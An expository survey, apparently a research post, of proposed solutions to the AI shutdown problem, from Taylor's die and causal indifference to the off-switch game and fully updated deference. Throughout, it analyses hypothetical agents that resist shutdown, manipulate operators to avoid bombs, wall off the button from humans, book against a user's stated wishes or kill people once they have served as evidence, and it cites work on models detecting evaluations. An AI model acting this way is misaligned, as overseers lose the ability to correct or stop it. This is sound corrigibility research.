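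The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because an agent could understand its training set-up perfectly and so know that the exception holds there and might not hold elsewhere. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. This supports Soares's view that a capable agent would represent the odd structure of its training. But people's wishes are independent of the agent in training, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will expect real people's wishes to depend on what it does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds that an optimal agent which looks only one step ahead need not learn how its acts change the world. That result is little help here, because pursuing V usually takes long plans.

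Experiments on language models offer some evidence for each side. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took 24 false claims and, for each one, trained a model on 40,000 generated documents that supported it. The model often kept its false belief even when told that its training had included a falsehood, or when a second model argued against it. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The belief that people never react to the AI's behaviour when deciding whether to stop it is narrower than a new law of gravity, but it conflicts with almost everything people have written about each other. The agent would also see evidence against it every day, so the belief is unlikely to last as an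 exception to what the agent otherwise knows about people.

Language models can also often tell when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction in the internal activations of all six open-weight models it examined.

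A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and Li and colleagues measured only recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in compliance. None of these experiments trained an agent on people whose wishes it could not affect and then released it among people whose wishes it could. They make it likely that a capable agent would notice the change, but they don't show whether it would then resist shutdown.

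tailcalled has considered removing the surprise by making the simulated people more realistic. The designers would first simulate how people react to the agent's current policy, then adjust those reactions so that the people either do or don't try to press the button. When training improved the policy, it would treat the reactions as fixed, so the agent would get no credit for changing them. The agent would be used to people who respond to it, but training would not directly reward it for exploiting this. tailcalled worries that an update of this kind could make the policy worse, or that training might never settle down. The agent would also know from the start that it can change people's minds, and Soares's argument that a general problem-solver may use knowledge in ways that training never rewarded would still apply.

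## Designs in which the agent ignores what people do

An agent that learns from people's behaviour has a reason to interfere with it. Another approach is to make that behaviour useless as evidence. If the agent can't infer from anything people say or do which objective applies, it gains no information by watching or frightening them, and only the button can redirect it.

### A die that fixes the button

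Jessica Taylor worked out a design of this kind in 2016. In it, the button can go down only at one particular moment. Before then, a hidden three-sided die is rolled. With a very small probability ε it lands on a, and an invisible mechanism holds the button up even if someone pushes it. With the same probability it lands on b, and the mechanism pushes the button down even if nobody touches it. Otherwise the die lands on its blank side and the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die.

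The agent scores V if the die lands on a, B if it lands on b, and nothing if it lands on the blank side. With equal weight on V and B, it maximises

U(π) = ε × (½ E[V | do(button = up), π] + ½ E[B | do(button = down), π]).

Since ε multiplies the agent's whole score, its size doesn't affect the agent's choices. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the agent knows that the button works normally 998 times in 1,000, but nothing that happens in those cases adds to its score. It therefore plans only for the two rare cases, in both of which pushing the button makes no difference.

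In the earlier example, the agent chooses between Leave, Prevent and Cause. The task is worth 10, meddling carries a penalty of 1, and shutting down earns a reward r. Leave scores (10 + r)/2, while Prevent and Cause both score (9 + r)/2. Leave is best for every r, so the designers don't have to readjust the reward whenever the agent's prospects change.

The agent still shuts down if the button is pressed, because the die then can't have landed on a, and B is the only objective that can still count. If the button isn't pressed, the agent pursues V. Until it's settled whether the button will be pressed, the agent prepares for both outcomes, and Taylor expects it to gather resources and put off important decisions.

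Soares's test is useless to this agent, because a frightened operator is just as likely to reach for the button when the die has landed on a as when it has landed on b. The reaction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the agent no evidence about how the die landed. The same is true of frowns and complaints.

### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt call this approach causal indifference and state it for any request to shut down. With H for the human's request, the agent maximises

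E[V | do(H = continue), π] + E[B | do(H = stop), π].

A causally indifferent agent plans as though nothing it does can affect whether it is asked to shut down. An agent under utility indifference does too, but it plans only for the case in which no request comes. The ability to shut down is useless in that case, so the agent may build helpers that lack it. A causally indifferent agent must also score well when the request comes, so it keeps itself and its helpers able to shut down.

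Carey and Everitt prove that, under two conditions, the result is what they call a shutdown instructable agent. It is obedient in the sense described earlier. It also keeps the human vigilant, meaning that the human asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them than stopping it. And it is cautious, meaning that if it shuts down, people can expect to do no worse than a neutral baseline. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a well-informed person wouldn't dare to switch it off.

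One condition is that an obedient policy exists. The other is that, once the penalty for ignoring a request is large enough, every policy that scores highest under the formula is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. This second condition assumes much of what a designer would want to prove, because indifference gives the agent no reason to inform the human properly. Carey and Everitt give an example in which causal indifference fails.

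They also propose having the agent maximise its objective with the three properties as constraints. But vigilance and caution are defined by what is really good for the human. As they acknowledge, a designer who could specify that could build an agent to maximise it instead.

tailcalled's formula has the same form as theirs, with people's attempt to press in place of their request. Taylor's has the button's position there. Which variable the designer fixes determines what the agent can learn from people.

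### What the agent misses

In another post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor formalised an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. The agent takes the chances of the button being up or down as given, and chooses the plan that would be best if those chances didn't depend on its choice. The chances it takes as given must match the ones the plan actually produces. The die design gives the same result if its two weights match the real chances.

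A commenter under that post showed what this agent misses with an example. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, the button goes down if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button goes down, a staple is worth 2 if the button stays up, and any other outcome is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails.

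| Policy | Value by the agent's calculation | What it really earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always a staple | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The agent always makes paperclips and earns 1.5, although following the coin would earn 2.5. It treats the button as unconnected to the coin, so it gives the best policy and the worst one the same value. If both products were worth the same, all four policies would tie, and the agent could follow the coin but would have no reason to.

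The coin stands for any precursor of a button press. The commenter's more realistic examples are people reaching for the button several turns before they press it, and people deciding to press it because lightning has struck the AI or because the AI has started making too many paperclips. A well-built AI would take such signs as a hint that its goal was wrong and begin a safe shutdown before it did more damage. The agent should therefore also be required to react to anything correlated with a press, without trying to influence the press. According to the commenter, Taylor knew of a version that did this but was not reflectively consistent, meaning roughly that an agent using it would want to switch to a different decision rule.

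Ignoring its own influence on the button can also cost the agent a great deal. In one of Taylor's examples, it has four options, and people press the button if it makes ten paperclips:

| Action | Score if the button is up | Score if the button is down | Value at even odds | What it would really score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
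| Make ten paperclips | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make nine paperclips | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |

No single action is stable. If the agent always made ten paperclips, the button would always be down, and shutting down at once would look better. If it always shut down at once, the button would always be up, and making paperclips would look better. The only solution is to choose between the two at random with equal probability. The agent then never presses or destroys the button, which is the purpose of the design. But half the time it shuts down when nobody has asked it to, and the other half it makes ten paperclips instead of shutting down, and people press the button. It expects to score 5 but scores 0 every time.

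In a ten-step version, people press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. Under one optimal policy, the agent stops after making seven in half the runs, and in the other half it makes ten, continuing after people press the button. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this and couldn't find a reflectively stable one.

### Bad bets and bombs

Taylor identified two problems with the die design itself. One is that the agent bets as though the button had nothing to do with people pushing it. Carey's coupon, described earlier, exploits a similar mistake once, but a bookmaker could exploit this one repeatedly by selling bets on either outcome. Suppose money is equally useful for V and for B. Then a ticket that pays $1 if the button stays up is worth 50 cents to the agent, even while someone is pushing the button. A ticket that pays $1 if the button goes down is also worth 50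 cents to it, even when nobody is near the button. If the bookmaker charges 40 cents for tickets that each have a 1% chance of winning, the agent loses an average of 39 cents per ticket.

The bets get worse if money is useful only for V, because money is then worthless to the agent if the button is pressed. For one cent, the agent would sell a promise to hand over everything it owns in that case, except what it needs to shut down. The buyer would then have a strong interest in getting the button pressed, even though the agent itself has no reason to influence the button.

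The other problem, which Taylor credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that people may turn to bombs when the button fails. Suppose they try to press it with probability 0.3, and bombs would reduce V from 10 to 0. When the mechanism holds the button up, the agent expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it leaves people alone. If it can manipulate them into not using bombs, and doing so lowers V by 1, it expects 9, so it manipulates them. With ε at 1 in 1,000, people push a button that the mechanism is holding up in only 3 runs out of 10,000, but the agent manipulates them in all 10,000.

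The earlier result that Leave is always best therefore holds only if the button is the only way to stop the agent. People could promise not to use bombs when the button fails, but Taylor considers that brittle and unrealistic. Taylor says both problems arise because the agent ignores nearly all the real probability, and was quite unsure whether any form of indifference avoids this.

### Two subagents with a veto

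John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) splits the agent into two subagents. The agent acts once, the button then goes down or stays up, and the agent acts again. One subagent maximises E[V | do(button = up)] and the other E[B | do(button = down)], each given whatever the agent has observed. If they don't agree on an action, the agent takes a default action the designers chose.

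Each subagent acts as though it were certain of the button's final position, but the two assume opposite positions. They can therefore agree that each will give the other full control if its assumption turns out to be wrong, since neither expects to lose anything by agreeing. Once the button's position is settled, the whole agent pursues V if the button is up and B if it is down.

The veto matters before that. Suppose the agent can build a helper in the first step, with these values for the two subagents:

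| First action | V, if the button is up | B, if the button is down | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Build a helper that ignores the button | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Build a helper that obeys the button | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

An agent that maximises the sum, as in Taylor's and tailcalled's designs, builds the helper that ignores the button. With the veto, the shutdown subagent rejects this helper because it is worse for that subagent than the default, and the two subagents can agree on the helper that obeys the button. The veto also works whatever scale the designers use for V and B, since each subagent compares only its own values.

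Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in their claim that the agent won't manipulate the button, and one commenter tried to show that it would. In the commenter's example, three cases are equally likely: the button is down, it is up, or the agent controls it. In the third case the agent has also won a paperclip lottery, which is worth 6 to the V subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. Everything else is worth 0. The V subagent averages over the cases with the button up, and the shutdown subagent averages over the cases with it down. If the agent holds the button up in the third case, their averages are 3 and 0. If it pushes the button down, they are 0 and −3, so both subagents prefer to hold it up.

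The reply was that this calculation conditions on the button's position, whereas the proposal intervenes on it. Under do(button = down), the shutdown subagent expects the button to be down whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by holding the button up. The mechanical arm in Soares and colleagues' coin example failed for the same reason. The commenter accepted this but had other objections.

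One commenter objected that neither subagent in Wentworth and Lorell's proposal has any reason to let people near the button. Both subagents are waiting to see whether it moves by itself, and both want an accurate reading. The commenter expected the button to end up in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no humans inside. The agent would protect the button from anyone who might cut its wires or block the camera, and so would keep out the people meant to use it. The objection is serious because a button that nobody can reach doesn't solve the shutdown problem, and it also applies to Taylor's die. Wentworth and Lorell say openly that their proposal doesn't try to make the agent maintain the button or keep its operators alive.

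Other objections under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* concern the veto:

- If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may like it best and veto everything else. The post assumes that the default is not the best outcome for either subagent, but finding such a default may be difficult.
- The veto may block investment. Suppose an action costs 1 now and brings 10 in every later step. If the shutdown subagent measured success in the same way, it would refuse, because it is sure that the agent will be off before the gains arrive. The reply was that B need not count those costs at all.
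- Either subagent can threaten to veto everything unless it gets a larger share. The post leaves open how to divide bargaining power between them, and would give most of it to the V subagent.
- The basic version allows for only one press. If the button stays up, the V subagent wins the bet and keeps control for good. Wentworth and Lorell's extension has one subagent for each time at which the button might first go down.

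The extension becomes unwieldy when people can do more than press a button. Ten yes-or-no instructions allow 1,024 sequences, each with its own subagent. If each subagent had an independent 1 per cent chance of vetoing a plan, about one plan in 30,000 would avoid a veto. The commenter who raised this problem still thought the proposal might plausibly solve the shutdown problem itself. Another commenter pointed out that subagents for neighbouring times would have nearly the same preferences.

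A later commenter asked why the design needs subagents, since a single agent could reject any action that does worse than the default under either objective. That would keep most of the benefit without the threats. It seems simpler, but still needs a good default and a rule for choosing among the remaining actions.

Splitting the agent into subagents also doesn't improve its estimate of whether the button will be pressed. Another reply in the same thread explained that the combined agent's probability of a button press mostly reflects each subagent's bargaining power. Taylor's weights and tailcalled's equal terms aren't forecasts either, so an outsider with an ordinary forecast can win money by betting against any of the three agents.

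### Ignoring how long the run will last

A more recent design leaves out the button. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent may prefer one ten-day run to another, but it has no preference between a ten-day run and a twenty-day run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

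Suppose a short run is worth 4 and a long one 10, and the agent can give up 1 unit of utility to raise the chance of a long run from 50 to 90 per cent. An ordinary agent does so, because its expected utility rises from 7 to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4. Thornley's agent only compares runs of the same length. Giving up the unit would leave it with 3 instead of 4 if the run is short, and 9 instead of 10 if it is long, so it keeps the unit.

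Training of this kind has some experimental support. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares. They scored each agent on usefulness and on neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each length of run. The agents scored close to the maximum on both. But a perfectly neutral agent with two lengths to choose from still brings about the longer one half the time. The neutrality score therefore measures whether the agent favours longer runs, not whether it stops when asked.

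Thornley's agent also seems to have the weakness in the coin example. A hand moving towards the switch is evidence that the run will be short, but the agent ignores how likely a short run is. For the same reason, it may accept bets at bad odds on when people will switch it off. Its beliefs can still be accurate, because the design changes its preferences and doesn't require it to believe that people have no effect on the button.

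### Where each design cuts the chain

In the real world, causes run from what the agent does to what people want, then to what they say and do, and from there to the button. Each design based on an intervention cuts this chain at a different place:

| Design | What it fixes | What still counts as evidence | Bets it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's die | The button's position | The button's position | Whether pushing the button moves it |
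| Wentworth and Lorell's subagents | The button's position | The button's position | Whether pushing the button moves it |
| Carey and Everitt's causal indifference | The human's request | The request and its effects | Whether people ask for a shutdown because of what they have seen |
| tailcalled's stop button | Whether people want to press | Precursors, attempts and presses | Whether people turn against an agent that misbehaves |
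| MIRI's hidden variable | A variable outside the physical world | Nothing | Possibly none that anyone could settle |

An intervention cuts a variable off only from its causes, so the agent can learn which case it is in only from things that happen after the cut. If the designers intervene on the button, a frown and a reaching hand both come before the cut, so the agent learns nothing from them. Both count as evidence if the designers intervene on people's wishes instead, because they then come after the cut. The post by tailcalled uses "wanting" and "trying" interchangeably, but the difference matters. If the designers fix only the attempt, a frown that comes before it is no longer evidence.

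tailcalled's cut comes closest to the requirement that the coin example brought out, because the agent reacts to precursors and sees no way to change the wish behind them. The price is that informative precursors may also be worth provoking. Moving the cut to the button removes that motive, but the agent then does nothing until the button goes down.

Cutting at the button also protects only the button. As Taylor's bombs illustrate, an agent that is indifferent to one switch can still resist every other way of stopping it. In the comments under *Stop button*, tailcalled made a related comparison between altering the agent's model of people and counterfactual planning, which alters its model of the physical world instead. tailcalled thought that altering the model of people was better suited to an agent that actively helps with a shutdown, and made the agent less likely to find a way round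 whatever the designers had blocked, but conceded that a false model of people would probably cause more trouble outside training.

Anyone who can see and push the button can win money from an agent that thinks pushing it has no effect. Winning money from tailcalled's agent is harder, because somebody has to get it to behave in a way that turns people against it. Such bets should come up less often but, like the $100,000 offer described earlier, they are more dangerous.

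The unpublished MIRI variant that Soares described avoids most of this. Its hidden variable has no physical causes or effects, so the agent's beliefs about people and buttons can stay accurate, and nobody could settle a bet on the variable itself. But on Soares's brief description, the agent could have a reason to get rid of the button, because a press makes it shut down without counting as evidence. With even odds and v = 2, the agent expects 1 from optimising and 0.5 from shutting down, and a press doesn't change those odds. If it foresees a 30 per cent chance of a press, it would give up as much as 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to prevent one. tailcalled's agent has an incentive to keep the button only because it believes that people's behaviour is informative.

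## When a shutdown request is evidence about what is good for people

Most of the designs described so far rely on the shutdown objective B. Another approach omits B and gives the agent a single goal, the good of the human it works for. The agent is unsure what that good consists of. If the human tries to switch it off, that is evidence that its plan would do harm, and an agent with this goal has no reason to carry out a harmful plan.

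### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot has a plan that is worth x to the human. The human knows x, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the plan and wait, so that the human can either let it go ahead or switch it off. Both players get the same payoff, because the robot's only aim is to do well by the human:

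| Robot's move | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it run |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | x | x |
| Propose the plan and wait | 0 | x |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the plan go ahead if x is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Let G be the part of the plan's expected value that comes from the cases in which x is positive. Let L be the expected loss from the cases in which x is negative, written as a positive number. Acting at once yields G − L, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields G, because the human stops the plan in exactly the cases that make up L. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G. Its lead over the better of the two is

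Δ = min(G, L).

The paper's first theorem is that this lead is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could either help or harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Good's theorem about free evidence, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether x is above or below zero.

Neth retells an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. If Rob books without asking, the expected value is 10, the middle of the range. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so the expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18. The difference of 8 is L, which equals the 40 per cent chance of a bad booking times its average loss of 20.

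Rob also has little reason to manipulate Alice's answer. If it charmed her into approving everything, it would get 10 instead of 18, because her answer would no longer rule out the bad hotels. It also has reason not to frighten her for information, since her distress counts against its only goal. The game doesn't rule out changing what Alice likes. Neth sets this aside but warns that it could matter, because an agent that aims to satisfy people's preferences may find it easier to change those preferences.

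This argument requires Alice's answer to depend on what the hotel is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that treats the human as a part of the environment that presses the switch at random. If the human lets the plan go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever the plan's value x, then waiting yields p times the plan's average value. That is never more than the robot would get by choosing the better of acting and switching off. With p = 0.6, Rob would get 6 by asking and 10 by booking, so it would book.

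The designs that make people's behaviour useless as evidence do so deliberately, and rely on B to give the agent a reason to shut down. The robot in the off-switch game has no B, so if it stops believing that people's decisions reflect what is good for them, it has no reason to obey them.

### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good plans and approve bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who lets the plan go ahead with probability

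1 / (1 + exp(−x/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. A human with a β close to zero almost never errs, and one with a very large β is close to tossing a coin. Mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. With β = 5, the human approves a plan worth −1 about 45 per cent of the time, a plan worth −10 about 12 per cent of the time, and a plan worth −50 almost never.

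Whether the robot should wait depends on how these mistakes compare with its own uncertainty. Take a plan that is worth either 10 or −10:

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7.8 |

When the robot is 90 per cent sure its plan is right, it does better to act without asking. With equal stakes on both sides, it waits only if it thinks its plan is more likely to be wrong than the human is. Here it puts the chance that its plan is wrong at 10 per cent, and the human errs 12 per cent of the time.

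Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has quite good information about what it should do, while the toddler would not understand a fault, let alone respond to it sensibly, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. If a robot is certain what its plan is worth, waiting for the human to decide whether to switch it off is optimal only if the human never errs.

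They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about x form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how fast the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better, so it measures how closely the human's choices track x. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections, in which the human overrides its best guess, came at random. The robot defers when its uncertainty multiplied by the slope is greater than that loss.

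In the paper's simulations, the robot achieves most when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it as uncertain as possible, as the formula might suggest, makes it less useful because it gives too little weight to what it already knows about its customers. This loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Too little uncertainty is also a problem, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct.

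Some apparent mistakes come from the way designers collect people's preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rework the game so that the human first sends the robot information about their preferences. They prove that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the human wants. A system that outputs a single best guess doesn't do this. They also point out that developers who train language models usually make people choose between two answers, even when people can't compare them. Someone who can't compare two answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that learns from those choices will underestimate how rational the person is, and will have less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues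 would let people say that they can't rank the options.

### Misread answers

Even if Alice makes no mistakes, Rob may get the wrong answer from her because the line is noisy, or because she lies, deceives herself or answers strategically. Neth works out how much of this error is possible before the theorem fails, using a version of the example in which Rob is more confident and thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only slightly more.

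Now let ε be the chance that the answer Rob receives is wrong, whichever answer is the right one. Asking then yields

(1 − ε) × 40.5 − ε × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent, the threshold Neth gives. In the earlier version of the example, where Rob is less sure of itself, asking is better until ε reaches 8/26, or about 31 per cent. For any error rate above zero, Rob will stop asking if it is confident enough.

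Neth distinguishes deferring to an answer from learning it. Suppose ε is 2 per cent and Alice appears to say no. Rob's probability that she would like the hotel falls from 90 per cent to about 16 per cent. But she could gain up to 90 and lose at most 10, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, and Rob would book the hotel against her stated wishes. Hearing the answer cannot lower Rob's expected score, because Rob can ignore it, but being bound by it does. An agent can therefore welcome information about what people want and still refuse to be bound by their decisions.

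Rob's behaviour is sensible if its starting beliefs are, because this hotel can please Alice a great deal but disappoint her only slightly. Neth objects that designers turned to the off-switch game because they couldn't write down what people want. Starting beliefs about what people want are presumably just as hard to write down, and they now determine whether the robot obeys. Neth repeats the objection with one of Russell's higher-stakes cases, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough in the plan and slightly doubts people's answers, it goes ahead without asking. Telling Rob that people's answers are always right wouldn't be a good fix, because an AI with such a naive view of people would do badly at many real tasks.

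How a robot interprets people's actions also affects whether they can correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two block shapes. At one stage, someone who wants the first shape has to put the next block at the side, while someone who wants the second can put it at the side or on top. A robot that assumes people are just doing the task expects someone who wants the second shape to choose each position half the time, so a block at the side only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot initially gave the second shape a probability above two thirds, it still favours that shape and completes it. A block on top would make the robot more confident in the second shape, so a person who wants the first has no move that can correct it.

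The robot can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then have put the block on top, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first. By the same reasoning, a robot that takes a hand on the off switch as a deliberate message should give it more weight than one that sees it as just another movement.

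### Asking more than once

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the robot makes one decision and can ask the human without penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes both assumptions. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the family of games that includes this one.) In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible plans. It proposes the first, the human tells it to shut down, and it correctly concludes that this plan is bad. But the other plan might be good, and the robot has 99 rounds left to find out, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the second plan.

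The post's remedy is to let the human answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". If people say "wait" whenever some other plan would be worth doing, then "shut down" means that no plan is worth doing, and the robot has no reason to stay on. This is a neat solution for two plans, but it is less convincing for a capable agent, because the human would need to know the value of every plan the agent might come up with.

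Asking also takes people's time. A household robot that checked before picking up each mug would hardly be worth having, so the best policy is to act without asking when it is reasonably sure. Rob would give up as much as 8 units of value to ask Alice in the first hotel example, but only 0.5 in the second. The post argues that robots like these tend to fail mildly, by pausing or looking for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan the human has just rejected. That is a fair description of the robot with 100 rounds, but a robot that acts without asking gives people no chance to reject its plan.

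### When each side knows something

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side have private information. In their file-deletion game, a human wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

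| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide from the version alone. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 for version 1.0 and 2 for version 2.0, so the human approves it only on version 2.0. The average payoff over all four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which the human again approves only on version 2.0. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The human is perfectly rational and both sides want the same thing, yet the assistant does better by sometimes acting without asking.

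Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In the file-deletion game, if the human didn't know the version either, the best possible average would be 0.5, and the pair could achieve it by having the assistant always ask and the human always approve. Once the human knows the version, the pair achieves a higher average, but always asking is no longer optimal, so the assistant has a reason to act alone.

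Complete communication solves the problem. If the assistant could tell the human which kind of code it had, the human would approve only the two combinations that work. The average would be 8/4 = 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can make all the decisions. But they also show that limited communication can make the assistant defer less. This is likely to apply to an AI that sees much more than it can explain, which is also the kind people most want to be able to stop.

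### A wrong model of what people value

In the comments under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one reader argued that a robot with a wrong model of people, or of what they might value, is a worse problem than people's irrationality, because a robot that knows exactly how people err can allow for their errors.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can choose a safe plan, which is worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, which is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on the human's tastes. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both figures are higher than 1, so the faulty robot carries out the risky plan whatever the human says. It treats an order to shut down as a mistake by the human, because it believes that shutting down would be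 the wrong choice whatever the human's tastes.

The disaster happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average whatever orders they give. An off switch doesn't change this if the robot obeys it only when it sees a reason to.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order helps. The human can order the safe plan and then shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This yields 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky plan by a route on which the shutdown order never takes effect, it will take that route and cause the loss anyway.

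Carey also considers a safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if its model has predicted people's orders badly. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one will pass this test. Because the two actions look the same to the robot, the human seems to order the same thing every time, and the robot predicts this perfectly. It then performs the bad action once the trial is over.

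The theorems about deference assume that the robot's starting beliefs and reward function are sound. People want a stop button mainly for cases in which assumptions like these fail. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The robot should have no reason to remove the module and some small reason to keep it. The aim is sensible, but it brings back the original shutdown problem, because the designers again have to give the robot a reason to leave its switch alone, and that reason can't depend on what the robot believes is good for people.

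Benavoli and colleagues also rely on more than inference. They propose that obeying a shutdown instruction should have lexical priority over the robot's other tasks, meaning that no amount of success at those tasks can make up for disobeying. The robot then obeys whether or not it agrees that its plan is harmful. This avoids the problem of a confident robot overruling people, but if the robot also compares risks in this way, it would give up any amount of useful work to make a failure to obey even slightly less likely.

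### Fully updated deference

So far the robot has learnt about the human's good only by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. In the hotel example, if 5 per cent of Alice's answers are wrong, asking her yields 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7. If her emails revealed her true preference, Rob would do better to read them and make the choice itself, which would yield 18.

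Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this into a general objection, which Yudkowsky has defended. An AI is considering three candidates for what it ought to achieve, and it believes that people know which is right. It starts to pursue the first. When its programmers move towards the shutdown button, it concludes that the first candidate is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. The figures below are invented. They give the share of the best possible result that each option achieves on average:

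| Option | Expected share |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the first candidate | 0 |
| Choose one of the other two and pursue it | 0.5 |
| Divide its efforts between those two | 0.5 |
| Shut down and let people pursue what they want | 0.6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which candidate is right, then pursue it | 0.95 |

The AI would shut down if it didn't have the last option, even though people achieve much less than it could if it knew the right goal. With that option, it resists shutdown. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to consult people but not to let them stop it.

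*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, and point out that without them it will never be sure of the colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. It valued people only as evidence about the colour, so it had no use for them once they had answered. tailcalled's agent scraps its shutdown button for a similar reason once it is confident that nobody will want to use it.

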